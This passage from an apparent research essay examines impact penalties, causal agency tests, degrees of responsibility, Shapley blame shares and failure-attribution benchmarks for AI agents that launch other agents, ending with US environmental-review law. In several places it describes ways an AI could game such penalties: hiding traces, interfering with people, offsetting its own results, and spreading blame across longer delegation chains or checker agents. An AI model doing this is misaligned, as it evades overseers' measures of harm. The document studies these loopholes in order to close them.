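Counting changes "whoever makes them" includes changes that people freely choose to make. Suppose the firm spends the money it saved on a new employee, and the partner, having lost its records, moves to a competitor. Neither would have happened without the AI, so both add to its impact. Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that this may leave no safe value of μ. Even news that an AI had done something could spread and affect economic policy or the later development of AI. The AI could then only do nothing or have a large impact.

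Such a penalty also gives the AI a reason to stop people from reacting. This is explicit in another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures, which is based on how much evidence an ideal reasoner would need, perhaps fifty years later, to tell whether anyone had ever switched the AI on. The less evidence needed, the higher the impact. An AI with this penalty does best if it leaves no trace, which is bad when people need records of what it launched.

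Researchers call it interference when an AI blocks other people's activity to keep its penalty low. Krakovna and colleagues' sushi test shows that a penalty alone can cause this. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it usually left the dish alone. With relative reachability or attainable utility measured from the starting state, the score fell to 0. With either inaction baseline, it was close to 1. These baselines protect activity that would have gone on without the AI, such as the meal, but not activity that the AI prompted, such as the firm's hiring.

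A baseline of inaction from the start also has the problem of offsetting, which here means that the AI undoes the benefit of its own task. The lower storage bill is a departure from the world in which the AI never acted, so once the AI has its reward, it could fill the free space with junk until the bill is back where it was. In the vase test, an unpenalised agent scored 0.98, and one penalised using discounted relative reachability and this baseline scored 0. Naiff and Goel add that undoing an old change may do serious harm, because people have made decisions that rely on the change.

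Lindner and colleagues want a baseline that permits only some offsetting. An AI should undo things it did only as a means to its task, like opening the door, and leave the results of the task alone. In the storage example, it should remove the script once the bill has fallen and keep the bill low. Neither inaction baseline achieves this, because inaction from the start encourages the AI to undo both the means and the result, and the stepwise version gives it no reason to undo either. Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph of the task and protecting everything downstream of the goal from being undone. That requires a task with a clear finish, and they leave open how to extend the method to tasks that earn reward continuously, such as keeping a monthly bill down.

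### Which changes are bad?

A measure of change doesn't distinguish harmful changes from beneficial ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It chooses the reaction that produces the least waste per unit of output, although most of that waste is toxic and another reaction would release only harmless gases. Adjusting the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because the plant either shuts down or may keep releasing toxic waste. The same penalty would discourage the AI from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a way to do so at no cost. The designer therefore still has to decide how good or bad different changes are, which an impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

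Some work from 2026 accepts this and counts much less. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes pricing the risk of an AI's actions as an insurer would. An action counts only if it changes an outside component named in a contract, such as a financial ledger or a production system, compared with an agreed "do nothing" action. The change must also be one that the AI can't freely and immediately reverse by itself. This excludes elections and planetary orbits. But the test looks only one step ahead, so launching the cleaning agent would count only if the launch itself changed one of the named components. Installing the script probably would, since the paper gives code deployment as an example. *Task Success Is Not Enough* narrows the count differently, by including only changes that the user had not authorised.

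Both proposals are practical, but they abandon the original goal of catching harms that nobody thought to list. General side-effect penalties have changed less. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes them as penalising departures from a baseline, typically one in which the agent takes no action.

### Could a measure single out created agents?

A designer might compromise by counting what the creator and its created agents do, but not what free people do. The measure would then need a way to identify created agents. Armstrong's boulder example is an argument that this can't be done, because momentum fixes the boulder's path as firmly as a program fixes the path of a simple robot. The nightly script in the storage example corresponds to the boulder.

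The commenter who brought up Alice and Bob's son Carl and the broken vase was making a related point, that the attainable utility penalty doesn't distinguish people from created agents. Simple measures had done surprisingly well in simple worlds, but the commenter expected that a robust measure for complicated worlds would need to include particular facts about those worlds. Created agents differ at least as much as children of different ages, ranging from scripts with no discretion to successors that may have more discretion than their creators.

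Turner replied that responsibility is a "red herring" in impact measurement. His reasons were that simple measures already scaled well to complex environments and that impact has a fairly simple conceptual solution, which he had set out in a series of posts.

A deterrent may not need a theory of blame, but an outcome-based R would still count the firm's new employee and the partner's move to a competitor just as it counts the deletion. Leaving them out requires a rule about whose choices the AI answers for. The Game of Life tests don't settle this, because they contain no created agents and no people who react. The commenter's view therefore seems stronger for any AI that works among people.

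### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a formal way to recognise agents, which it defines as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it knew that its customers responded differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not, however well it reduces the flow of water, because it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider.

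In their example, a mouse on slippery ice can go left or right, and the cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If an experimenter changes this so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn of the change, the mouse starts going left. The method represents each rule, such as where the cheese tends to be, as a variable that the experimenter can change. A choice counts as a decision if the rule behind it responds to a change in some later rule, and stops responding once the choice no longer affects anything. An outcome counts as a goal if the agent still responds to it after the experimenter has cut off all of the outcome's effects.

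Suppose the storage provider switches to a flat fee, so deleting files no longer saves money. If the cleaning agent learns of this, it will presumably stop deleting, so it is an agent. If it would react the same way even if the bill had no further effect on the firm, lowering the bill is its goal. But if it would have written the same script whether or not the partner had a backup, the loss of the partner's records was a side effect rather than a goal.

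The script keeps deleting every night under the flat fee, so by itself it is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same result for a thermostat. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known about the change. So the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Likewise, the cleaning agent would not have written the script if it had known about the flat fee, so the script and its writer together pass the test.

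This partly answers the boulder argument. Instead of asking what the boulder could have decided, the designer can ask whether the creator would have rolled it differently if boulders behaved differently. If so, the boulder belongs with its creator. But the test identifies the effects a system is trying to cause, and an impact measure is mostly meant to capture accidental ones.

The method has trouble with helpers that share their creator's goal. In one example, a human and a robot pursue the same objective, and the procedure attributes all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it. But this merging might help in the storage example, where the procedure would treat the first AI and the cleaning agent as one if both aim only at a lower bill. Armstrong's escape relies on a penalty that measures only the creator, so measuring the merged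 pair might prevent it. Merging them would not help divide the 100 between them.

The procedure is also hard to apply in practice. It requires experiments in which someone changes each rule and observes the response, and its proof of correctness assumes that every agent responds optimally. On day 0, the agent doesn't exist yet, so the designer would have to run these experiments in simulation.

### The choice of what to include

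The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues explain that if a model omits a real decision but includes its direct consequences, the procedure labels those consequences as decisions. So if a model left out the cleaning agent, the script could appear to be the decision-maker. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure can find an agent in one version of a model and none in another that is essentially the same. It proposes a continuous measure of how goal-directed a system is, instead of a yes-or-no answer.

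Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every such judgment depends on choices the observer makes first. These are where the system ends, which variables might cause its actions, what makes a goal meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The script, for example, deletes different files on different nights. That is adaptation if any change in output counts, but the script never adapts if only a change of rule counts. An observer can also draw the boundary around the script alone or include its writer. The paper's argument is philosophical, and it leaves a formal proof to later work.

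Other recent papers mostly treat devices like the script as less than full agents. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes a thermostat as a "delegated system" rather than a "delegated agent" because it only compares the temperature with a setting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't establish whether a system is an agent, since outside constraints may hide what it is able to do. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on that of Kenton and colleagues, and describes a thermostat as reacting to measurements with no model of outcomes beyond what its design implies.

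For an impact measure, whether the script counts as an agent matters less than where the designer draws the boundary around the first AI. The partner loses 100 either way, and the designer can simply include everything the AI sets running. Even a perfect test of agency wouldn't be enough to place this boundary, because the firm's new employee would pass it just as the cleaning agent does. The relevant difference is that the AI launched the cleaning agent but not the employee. A person whom the AI persuades to delete the files is an intermediate case, and the causal test doesn't determine whether that person belongs inside the boundary.

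## How can one harm be divided between creator and created agent?

The partner's loss of 100 counts if the boundary is drawn around the first AI and everything it sets running, but that boundary doesn't determine how much of the loss to attribute to the first AI, the cleaning agent or the script. Whether an AI gains by delegating depends partly on whether each agent is graded separately or a fixed total is divided among them.

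### Actual causation

The but-for test finds too few causes when several acts would each have been enough. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) begins with an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No single vote made a difference, so by the but-for test no vote caused the victory. In the paper's other example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw isn't a but-for cause either.

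To handle such cases, they use a definition of actual cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. The modeller describes a situation with variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the others. An act is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a contingency, meaning a set of changes to other variables, under which the outcome depends on the act. Once the modeller has made these changes, removing the act prevents the outcome and keeping the act preserves it. The outcome must also survive if the modeller resets any variables on the path from the act to the outcome to their actual values.
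3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Suzy's throwing and sneezing together are not a cause, because the throw is enough.

If the contingency is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. In the election, the contingency is that five other voters switch sides. The result is then 6–5, and one more switch would reverse it. Each of the 11 votes is therefore a cause.

Resetting variables to their actual values excludes Billy as a cause. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle. But his rock never actually hit, so the modeller resets "Billy's rock hits" to "no", and the bottle then stays whole without Suzy's throw, even though Billy throws. This works only if the model has a separate variable for each rock hitting the bottle. If the only variables are the two throws and the bottle, both children count as causes.

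### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. An act that is not a cause has degree 0. In an 11–0 election, each voter has degree 1/6, because five others would have to switch before the outcome depended on that voter. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has degree 1.

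In the storage example, removing any one link in the chain (the first AI, the cleaning agent or the script) would have saved the records, so k = 0 and every link has degree 1. If degree 1 means responsibility for the whole loss, the three links together are responsible for 300 units.

Now suppose the first AI launches two cleaning agents with a single command, and each writes a script that would delete the records on the same night. Each agent is decisive only if the other is absent, so each has degree 1/2. Their creator keeps degree 1, because neither agent would exist without its command. Launching a redundant helper therefore reduces the helpers' degrees but not the creator's.

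When the two scripts run at different times, the earlier script's degree depends on a modelling choice. If one runs on day 30 and the other on day 31, the later script finds nothing to delete and has degree 0. The earlier script has degree 1 if the modeller allows a contingency in which the later one runs, finds the records and leaves them alone. If the modeller excludes that contingency as unrealistic, the earlier script has degree 1/2.

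The measure also assigns responsibility to the three backup scripts, none of which was a but-for cause because losing any two backups makes the records unrecoverable. Removing one script makes the other two decisive, so each of the three has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes research by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged individuals' responsibility for a group's result in a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted these judgements better than a simple counterfactual model did, and better than a model based on how far each player's count was from the right answer. This supports the measure as a description of human judgement, but it doesn't show whether the measure would make a good penalty for an AI.

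### Dividing a fixed total

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a total among the agents that produced it. Imagine adding the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the loss rises when each agent joins. An agent's share is its average over all the orders:

share of i = average of [v(B with i) − v(B)],

where B is the set of agents that joined before i, and v(B) is the loss if only those agents act. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses this rule to distribute credit and blame among language-model agents. Its argument that the rule is fair relies on three properties: equal agents receive equal shares, agents with no effect receive zero, and the shares add up to the total.

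Suppose the loss requires the creator, the cleaning agent and the script. If we add them one at a time, the loss stays at zero until the third joins, when it jumps to 100. Each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each receives a share of 33.3. If the cleaning agent deletes the records without a script, only two are needed and each receives 50. In general, a creator at the top of a chain of n necessary links receives 100/n.

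A creator can therefore lower its share by adding links to the chain of agents. The table uses the earlier figures, where the lower bill is worth 40 to the first AI, and shows how high μ, the weight on the penalty, must be to prevent the harm.

| How the records are deleted | Creator's degree of responsibility | Creator's Shapley share | With Shapley shares, the penalty deters the creator if μ is above |
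|---|---|---|---|
| The first AI deletes them itself | 1 | 100 | 0.4 |
| It launches a cleaning agent, which deletes them | 1 | 50 | 0.8 |
| The cleaning agent writes a script, which deletes them | 1 | 33.3 | 1.2 |
| It launches two cleaning agents, either of which is enough | 1 | 66.7 | 0.6 |

At μ = 1, the first AI would lose 60 by deleting the records itself and 10 by launching a cleaning agent to do it. With a script as well, it gains 6.7, so it goes ahead. The loss to the partner is 100 in every case. (Developers can play a similar trick on environmental review by splitting up a project.)

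Redundant helpers increase the creator's share. With two cleaning agents, the creator completes the group needed to cause the loss unless it joins first, so its share is two thirds of the loss and each cleaning agent's is one sixth. A creator that wanted a small Shapley share would thus build a long chain in which every link is necessary. But such a chain breaks if any link fails, which limits how long a creator would want to make it.

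The two approaches can be combined. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that extends the structural-equation approach by using the Shapley value to distribute blame. Combining them does not by itself prevent a creator from reducing its share of blame by lengthening the chain, because any rule that divides a fixed total of blame equally among equally necessary links gives each link less as the chain grows.

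### Can a rule remove the advantage of delegating?

An AI that deletes 100 records itself is responsible for all 100. If delegating should never reduce its responsibility, it must also be responsible for all 100 when agents it created delete them. Then either the created agents are responsible for none, or the total exceeds 100. A smaller fixed share for the creator, such as half regardless of the chain's length, would remove the reason to add a second or third link, but the first delegation would still halve the creator's penalty.

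Giving created agents no share of the responsibility leaves them no reason to be careful. In the storage example, the cleaning agent chose to write a script that runs every night without checking who needs the files, and it may be the only agent able to foresee the problem. This option also doesn't identify a single creator, because the cleaning agent created the script and is therefore both a creator and a created agent.

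Letting the total exceed 100 is what degrees of responsibility do in a chain. It resembles the rule that Tomašev and colleagues propose, under which each agent answers for the whole task it accepted. The obvious cost is that such responsibilities can't serve directly as shares of a bill. If the partner lost 100, a court can't collect 300 to compensate it, so it needs a further rule about who pays. (The law on delegates has several.)

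For penalties inside an AI's objective, the excess matters less because no money changes hands, but it can still make the agents too cautious. Suppose a project is worth 120, causes a loss of 100 and needs three agents, each of which receives credit for 40 of the benefit. At μ = 1, the project is worth doing by the designer's measure, but each agent weighs its 40 against the full loss of 100 and refuses. To prevent this, the designer would have to count the whole benefit, as well as the whole harm, in each agent's objective.

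Another option is to treat a creator and everything it launched as one agent when calculating shares. If the firm's instruction was also necessary, the firm and the group of AIs would each receive 50, however many links the group contained. The first AI would have to bear the group's whole share, because dividing it within the group would restore the advantage of adding links. This approach requires a reliable way to tell which agents belong to the group, and it gives the first AI a reason to work through agents outside the group, such as people it persuades.

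The full-responsibility rule seems better for penalties meant to deter a launch. Crediting benefits in the same way can correct overcounting, whereas a penalty that shrinks with each added link fails in the cases it is meant to prevent. Shapley shares are more useful when a fixed sum has to be divided and the agents can't change the length of the chain.

### Fallback plans and agents that react

Degrees of responsibility also have a loophole, because an agent can lower its own degree by having a fallback plan for causing the same harm. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies agents that act repeatedly and respond to what they observe. In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always uses the second if the water is not yet poisoned.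 The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Preventing the death takes two changes, because stopping the first poisoning would trigger the second. The assassin's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2, whereas it would be 1 without the fallback plan.

Similarly, the first AI could halve its degree by planning to launch the cleaning agent on day 1 if it had not done so on day 0. To prevent this, Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude an agent's own fallback acts when they count the changes needed. They also average over many possible causes, where Chockler and Halpern use only the one that gives the agent the highest degree. Their formula for agent i is

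degree = Σ b(m/k) / Σ b.

The sums run over all the causes, each paired with a contingency. For each pair, m is the number of the agent's acts in the cause, k is the number of acts in the cause and contingency together, minus the agent's own acts in the contingency, and b is the pair's weight. Under this formula, the assassin has degree 1 with or without the fallback plan.

The paper also adds two requirements to the definition of a cause. The first, "counterfactual eligibility", is that an act can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the alternative course of events. The assassin's decision not to poison the water a second time fails this requirement, because the assassin made it knowing the water was already poisoned. It therefore belongs in the contingency and not in the cause.

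The other requirement, "actual cause-witness minimality", is that the cause and its contingency together contain nothing superfluous. In the example that motivates it, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine. The assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. Under the version of Halpern and Pearl's definition that the paper tests, the bodyguard's choice is a cause, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the result. With the added requirement, the bodyguard's choice no longer counts as a cause.

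This matters for created agents because they often react to their creators. Suppose the first AI can lock only one of two folders, both of which the partner needs, and the cleaning agent empties whichever is unlocked. Without the second requirement, the first AI's attempt to protect a folder would count as a cause of the loss. (Launching such an agent may still be a cause.)

To see how often the requirements matter, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each player holds cards numbered from 1 to N. In every round, each player bids a card for a face-up prize card, and the team with the higher total wins it. Two agents with fixed rules played as a team against two partly random opponents. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents lost or drew and searched for small sets of different moves that would have won. One drawn five-round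 game had 19 pairs of causes and contingencies.

In six-round games, the two agents play 12 cards in total. In at least half of these games, Halpern and Pearl's definition violated the eligibility requirement for two or more cards, and the but-for definition violated it for three or more. Correcting violations of the eligibility and minimality requirements changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest change in any game, adding both agents' changes together, ranged from 50 to 112 percent depending on the method of assigning degrees. Minimality violations altered the results of Chockler and Halpern's measure in only 1 of the 250 games, but this measure was the most sensitive to eligibility violations.

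The experiments assume full knowledge of the agents' rules and of every chance event, and they find causes by exhaustive search. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, note that exact degrees of responsibility are intractable to compute in general. Their tree-search method approximates these degrees and almost always did better than simpler searches in three card games. But when the chance events were unknown, a good approximation was sometimes impossible even with unlimited computing time.

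### Effects that pass through other agents

A designer may want to know how much of what the creator did worked through the agents it launched, without dividing the loss at all. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, propose a measure for this. It compares an action a with a reference action a*, and uses three simulated worlds:

- In the first, the agent takes action a.
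- In the second, it takes a*.
- In the third, it takes a*, but a chosen group of agents later act as they did in the first world. All other agents act as they did in the second.

The agent-specific effect on an outcome y is

ASE = P₃(y) − P₂(y),

where P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities of the outcome in the second and third worlds. Only the chosen agents' behaviour differs between those two worlds, so the difference is the part of the effect that passes through them.

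In an example with invented numbers, the first AI can tell the cleaning agent either to delete files without asking or to ask first. The chance of losing the partner's records is 60 percent with the loose instruction and 10 percent with the careful one, so the total effect is 50 percentage points. In the third scenario, the first AI gives the careful instruction, but the cleaning agent behaves as if it had received the loose one. If the chance of loss is then 50 percent, the agent-specific effect is 40 points. The other 10 points might arise because the loose instruction came with wider access to the firm's files.

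A large effect of this kind doesn't excuse the creator, because the creator's instruction still changed the cleaning agent's behaviour. The measure adds a way to detect a creator that, as in Armstrong's escape, does little harm directly but a lot through other agents.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested a version of the measure for past events in a simulation of sepsis treatment. An AI recommends treatments, and a simulated clinician with an adjustable level of trust in the AI can override them. They collected runs in which the patient died, then looked for cases where changing a single action by either agent would very probably have prevented the death. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40 percent of the alternative AI actions they found would have helped mostly because the clinician would have responded differently. When the clinician never overrode the AI, the measure correctly showed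 no effect through the clinician, while an older measure based on paths through a causal diagram still gave a positive value.

Records of what happened are generally not enough to calculate this measure, because they do not show what the agents would have done otherwise. The paper proves that the version for past events can be calculated under an added assumption about how chance affects each variable. In a second simulation, six agents moved through a network and tried to spread out evenly. Small errors in estimating the agents' behaviour had little effect on the results, but a wrong version of the assumption could make them considerably worse. It is easier to test what software agents would have done otherwise than what clinicians would have done, because a developer can often run the same agent again with a different instruction.

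### What the creator believed

Degrees of responsibility assume that all the facts are known, as they might be on day 31. When the first AI decides on day 0, it has only its beliefs. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect its act to have, given what it believed beforehand:

blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation.

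In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Likewise, if the first AI thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its launch will make the partner lose these records, and its launch would be decisive, its blame is 0.1, or 10 of the 100 units.

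Blame can be higher or lower than responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a marksman who wrongly believes he has the live bullet. Judged by his own beliefs, his degree of blame is 1, but his degree of responsibility is 0.

A measure of blame based on beliefs rewards ignorance, because an AI that never considers whether anyone needs the files has no blame for deleting them. Chockler and Halpern give a similar example of a doctor who treats a patient with a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 under the doctor's actual beliefs. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure, and the blame is high under the beliefs the doctor should have had. The formula is the same in both cases, but someone has to decide which beliefs to use. For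 a creator, that means setting a standard for how thoroughly it must investigate an agent before launching it.

Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, although they consider both necessary for moral judgements. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner later defined blameworthiness and intent in terms of actual causation. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that both concepts also depend on what the agent believed. In the storage example, intent distinguishes a creator that launches an agent to destroy the records from one that only accepts the risk of losing them, even if both assign the same probability to the loss.

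### Finding the agent at fault

Assigning responsibility requires knowing which acts contributed to the harm. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can identify such acts by reading records of tasks that groups of agents failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems in a test called Who&When. For each failure, three experts labelled the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive error. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

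An error counts as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, which is close to the but-for test. If there are several such errors, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest, which tends to put the blame on creators. In the storage example, the first AI would be at fault if launching the cleaning agent was a mistake.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule in its test, TraceElephant. The rule assigns a failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. This makes sense for developers who want to know what to repair, but if the same rule decided penalties, a creator could shift the blame by launching a second agent to check the first.

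Accuracy has improved since the first test, especially at finding the exact step. With GPT-4o as the judge, Zhang and colleagues identified the responsible agent most accurately by showing the model the whole record at once, and the exact step most accurately by showing it one step at a time. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same failures. Its method works backwards from the final result through the points where one agent handed work to another, so the judge has a shorter record to read.

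| Test and judge | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, Claude Sonnet 5.5, plain prompt | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When, Claude Sonnet 5.5, shortened records | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA, GLM-5.3-Flash, shortened records | 52.3% | 23.6% |

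The low scores on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures that average 156 steps, are a bad sign for chains of delegation that run for days. Missing information is another obstacle. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the system description from the records, accuracy fell to 54 percent for identifying the responsible agent and 17 percent for identifying the step.

Some high scores for finding the faulty step in a failed run reflect shortcuts. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger test, Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. This labels the faulty step clearly, but the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one of the systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on those labels found the faulty step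 at least 99.7 percent of the time. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1, without such training, scored 58.8 percent and lost only about 4 points.

The same audit covers a test in which several agents can be at fault, which is closer to the problem of dividing a harm. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7 percent of cases. On a score that gives partial credit, it did no better than a rule that blames every agent.

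None of these tests requires a judge to assign shares. Calculating Shapley shares directly would mean estimating the loss for every possible subset of agents, which is 8 subsets for three agents and 1,024 for ten. Re-running software makes this feasible for small groups if the records identify everyone involved, but they may not. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records an agent's request to an outside service but not which agent delegated the task, so a judge reading the log would not know there was a creator to consider.

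## How far along a chain of consequences does environmental review look?

To divide the partner's loss of 100 among the first AI, the cleaning agent and the script, we have to assume that the loss counts at all. Environmental reviewers have had to decide which effects count, and they do so before anyone acts, which is also when the first AI decides whether to launch the cleaning agent. Judges in the United States and Britain have used at least four tests for how far along a chain of consequences a reviewer must look, and the tests give different results in cases that resemble the storage example. None of the judges had AI in mind, so the applications to AI below are analogies rather than statements of law.

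### What an impact statement can compel

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a US federal agency to write an environmental impact statement, a detailed public account of an action's effects and the alternatives to it, before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. If the agency is unsure whether an action needs a statement, it can first write a shorter environmental assessment. If the assessment finds no significant effects, the agency publishes that finding and need not write the full statement.

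The Act does not tell agencies what to decide, so an agency can report that a road will drain a marsh and still build the road. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (2017) called the Act "primarily information-forcing" in a case about gas pipelines. But a court can set aside an approval if the agency left out an effect it should have examined, so a project's opponents have good reason to argue that a distant effect counts.

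In terms of the formula U = u − μR, an impact statement estimates the impact R but doesn't set its weight μ, so officials can give the estimate whatever weight they like. An AI with an impact penalty can't choose the weight, so every unit added to R lowers its score. Including a far-fetched effect in an impact statement takes an agency some research and a few pages, but including it in R could stop an AI from doing useful work. Omitting a real harm is also more serious in R, because an AI that takes account of harm only through R will ignore it, whereas an official may still hear about it from a newspaper and change course.

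### Direct, indirect and induced effects

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, defined direct and indirect effects for the whole federal government, in rules reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (1998). A direct effect is one that the action causes at the same time and place. An indirect effect comes later or farther away but is still reasonably foreseeable. Indirect effects can include "growth inducing effects", such as new patterns of land use or a denser population, and the resulting pollution. Agencies had to cover an action's harmful effects even if they expected it to do more good than harm.

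Highways are the usual example of induced growth. In *Growth-Induced Land Development Caused by Highway and Other Projects*, Mandelker (2013) wrote that agencies must consider the development that follows a highway as a significant indirect effect. He also found that court decisions paid limited attention to causation and foreseeability, although the rules included both in the definition of indirect effects.

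In the storage example, the cleaning agent's use of the firm's servers on day 0 would be a direct effect of the launch, and the deletion on day 30 would be an indirect effect. Hiring the new employee would be an induced effect, because the firm does it in response to the lower bill. The 1978 rules treat induced effects as a kind of indirect effect.

Economists use the two words differently. In studies of how spending spreads through an economy, "indirect" effects are a business's purchases from its suppliers, and "induced" effects are what households buy with the wages they earn. If the firm spends its savings on a new office, the builder's order for bricks is an indirect effect, and the bricklayer's restaurant meal is an induced one. A report that borrows figures from an economic study can easily put them under the wrong legal heading.

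### Rewriting the definition

CEQ's definitions lasted about four decades and then changed several times in six years. In 2020, CEQ dropped the categories of direct, indirect and cumulative effects. (A cumulative effect combines an action's effects with those of other actions.) The law firm Jones Day's *CEQ Finalizes Overhaul of NEPA Regulations and Narrows Consideration of Climate Change* (2020) explains that agencies had to consider only effects that were reasonably foreseeable and had a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the action. They were generally supposed to leave out effects that were remote in time or place, or came at the end of a long causal chain. A LexBlog account adds that the new definition excluded effects that the agency could not prevent or that would happen anyway.

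CEQ (2022) then restored the older categories. A year later, Congress amended the statute itself. The amended *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a statement on the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the proposed agency action". An earlier 2023 bill would have added the words about a reasonably close causal relationship, but the enacted version omits them. The omission is weak evidence that Congress rejected the idea, since the Supreme Court had already read that requirement into the Act.

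In January 2025, President Trump ordered CEQ to propose rescinding the central rules. CEQ removed them entirely on April 11, 2025, according to the White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026), and made the removal final on January 8, 2026, in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). CEQ still issues nonbinding guidance. In September 2025, it told agencies that they need not analyse other projects that are separate in time or place or outside their authority, according to the summary in Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026).

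Each agency's own procedures now govern most of what CEQ's rules used to govern, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Some of those procedures are changing too. The Interior Department, for example, wrote its rules to supplement CEQ's and has since rescinded part of them, according to a rule text republished by IHMM. As of 2026, the United States therefore has a statutory phrase, a set of court decisions and many agency procedures, but no single regulation that defines an effect.

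### Three Mile Island and the closeness of the cause

The requirement of a close causal link comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident while the other was shut down for refuelling. When the owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor, a group of residents argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should examine how the restart would affect their mental health. They described anxiety, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers, and feared that businesses would avoid the area.

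Everyone agreed that psychological health is part of health and that NEPA covers effects on health, but the court ruled unanimously for the Commission. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that NEPA concerns changes in the physical environment, and that a harm counts only if it has a reasonably close causal relationship to such a change, a test he compared to proximate cause in injury law. The restart would release warm water and a little radiation, which the Commission had considered. But the residents' distress came from the risk of another accident and their perception of that risk, and Rehnquist held that these intermediate steps made the causal chain too long for NEPA to cover.

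Rehnquist distinguished distress about a possible accident from the effects of an actual one. Agencies may have to consider what would happen if the reactor failed, and the Commission had done so. The size of the harm did not affect whether the causal link was close enough. In his example, strict new standards for hospitals might force some to close and cause many deaths, but those deaths would still not be environmental effects.

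The reasoning depends heavily on the purpose of review. Agencies have limited time, and Rehnquist doubted that they could tell distress about a risk from distress about losing a political argument. He also warned that the comparison with injury law was loose. A cause too remote for damages might still belong in an impact statement, or the reverse, because courts have to draw a "manageable line" that suits the purpose of each law.

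In the storage example, this test would count the deletion, which is an obviously harmful change to the firm's data. It would not count the worry the partner's staff felt when they learned that an AI can delete files, even if several of them resigned because of it. Leaving out such reactions would help with the problem Armstrong and Levinstein raised, that mere news of an AI's action can spread and affect economic policy.

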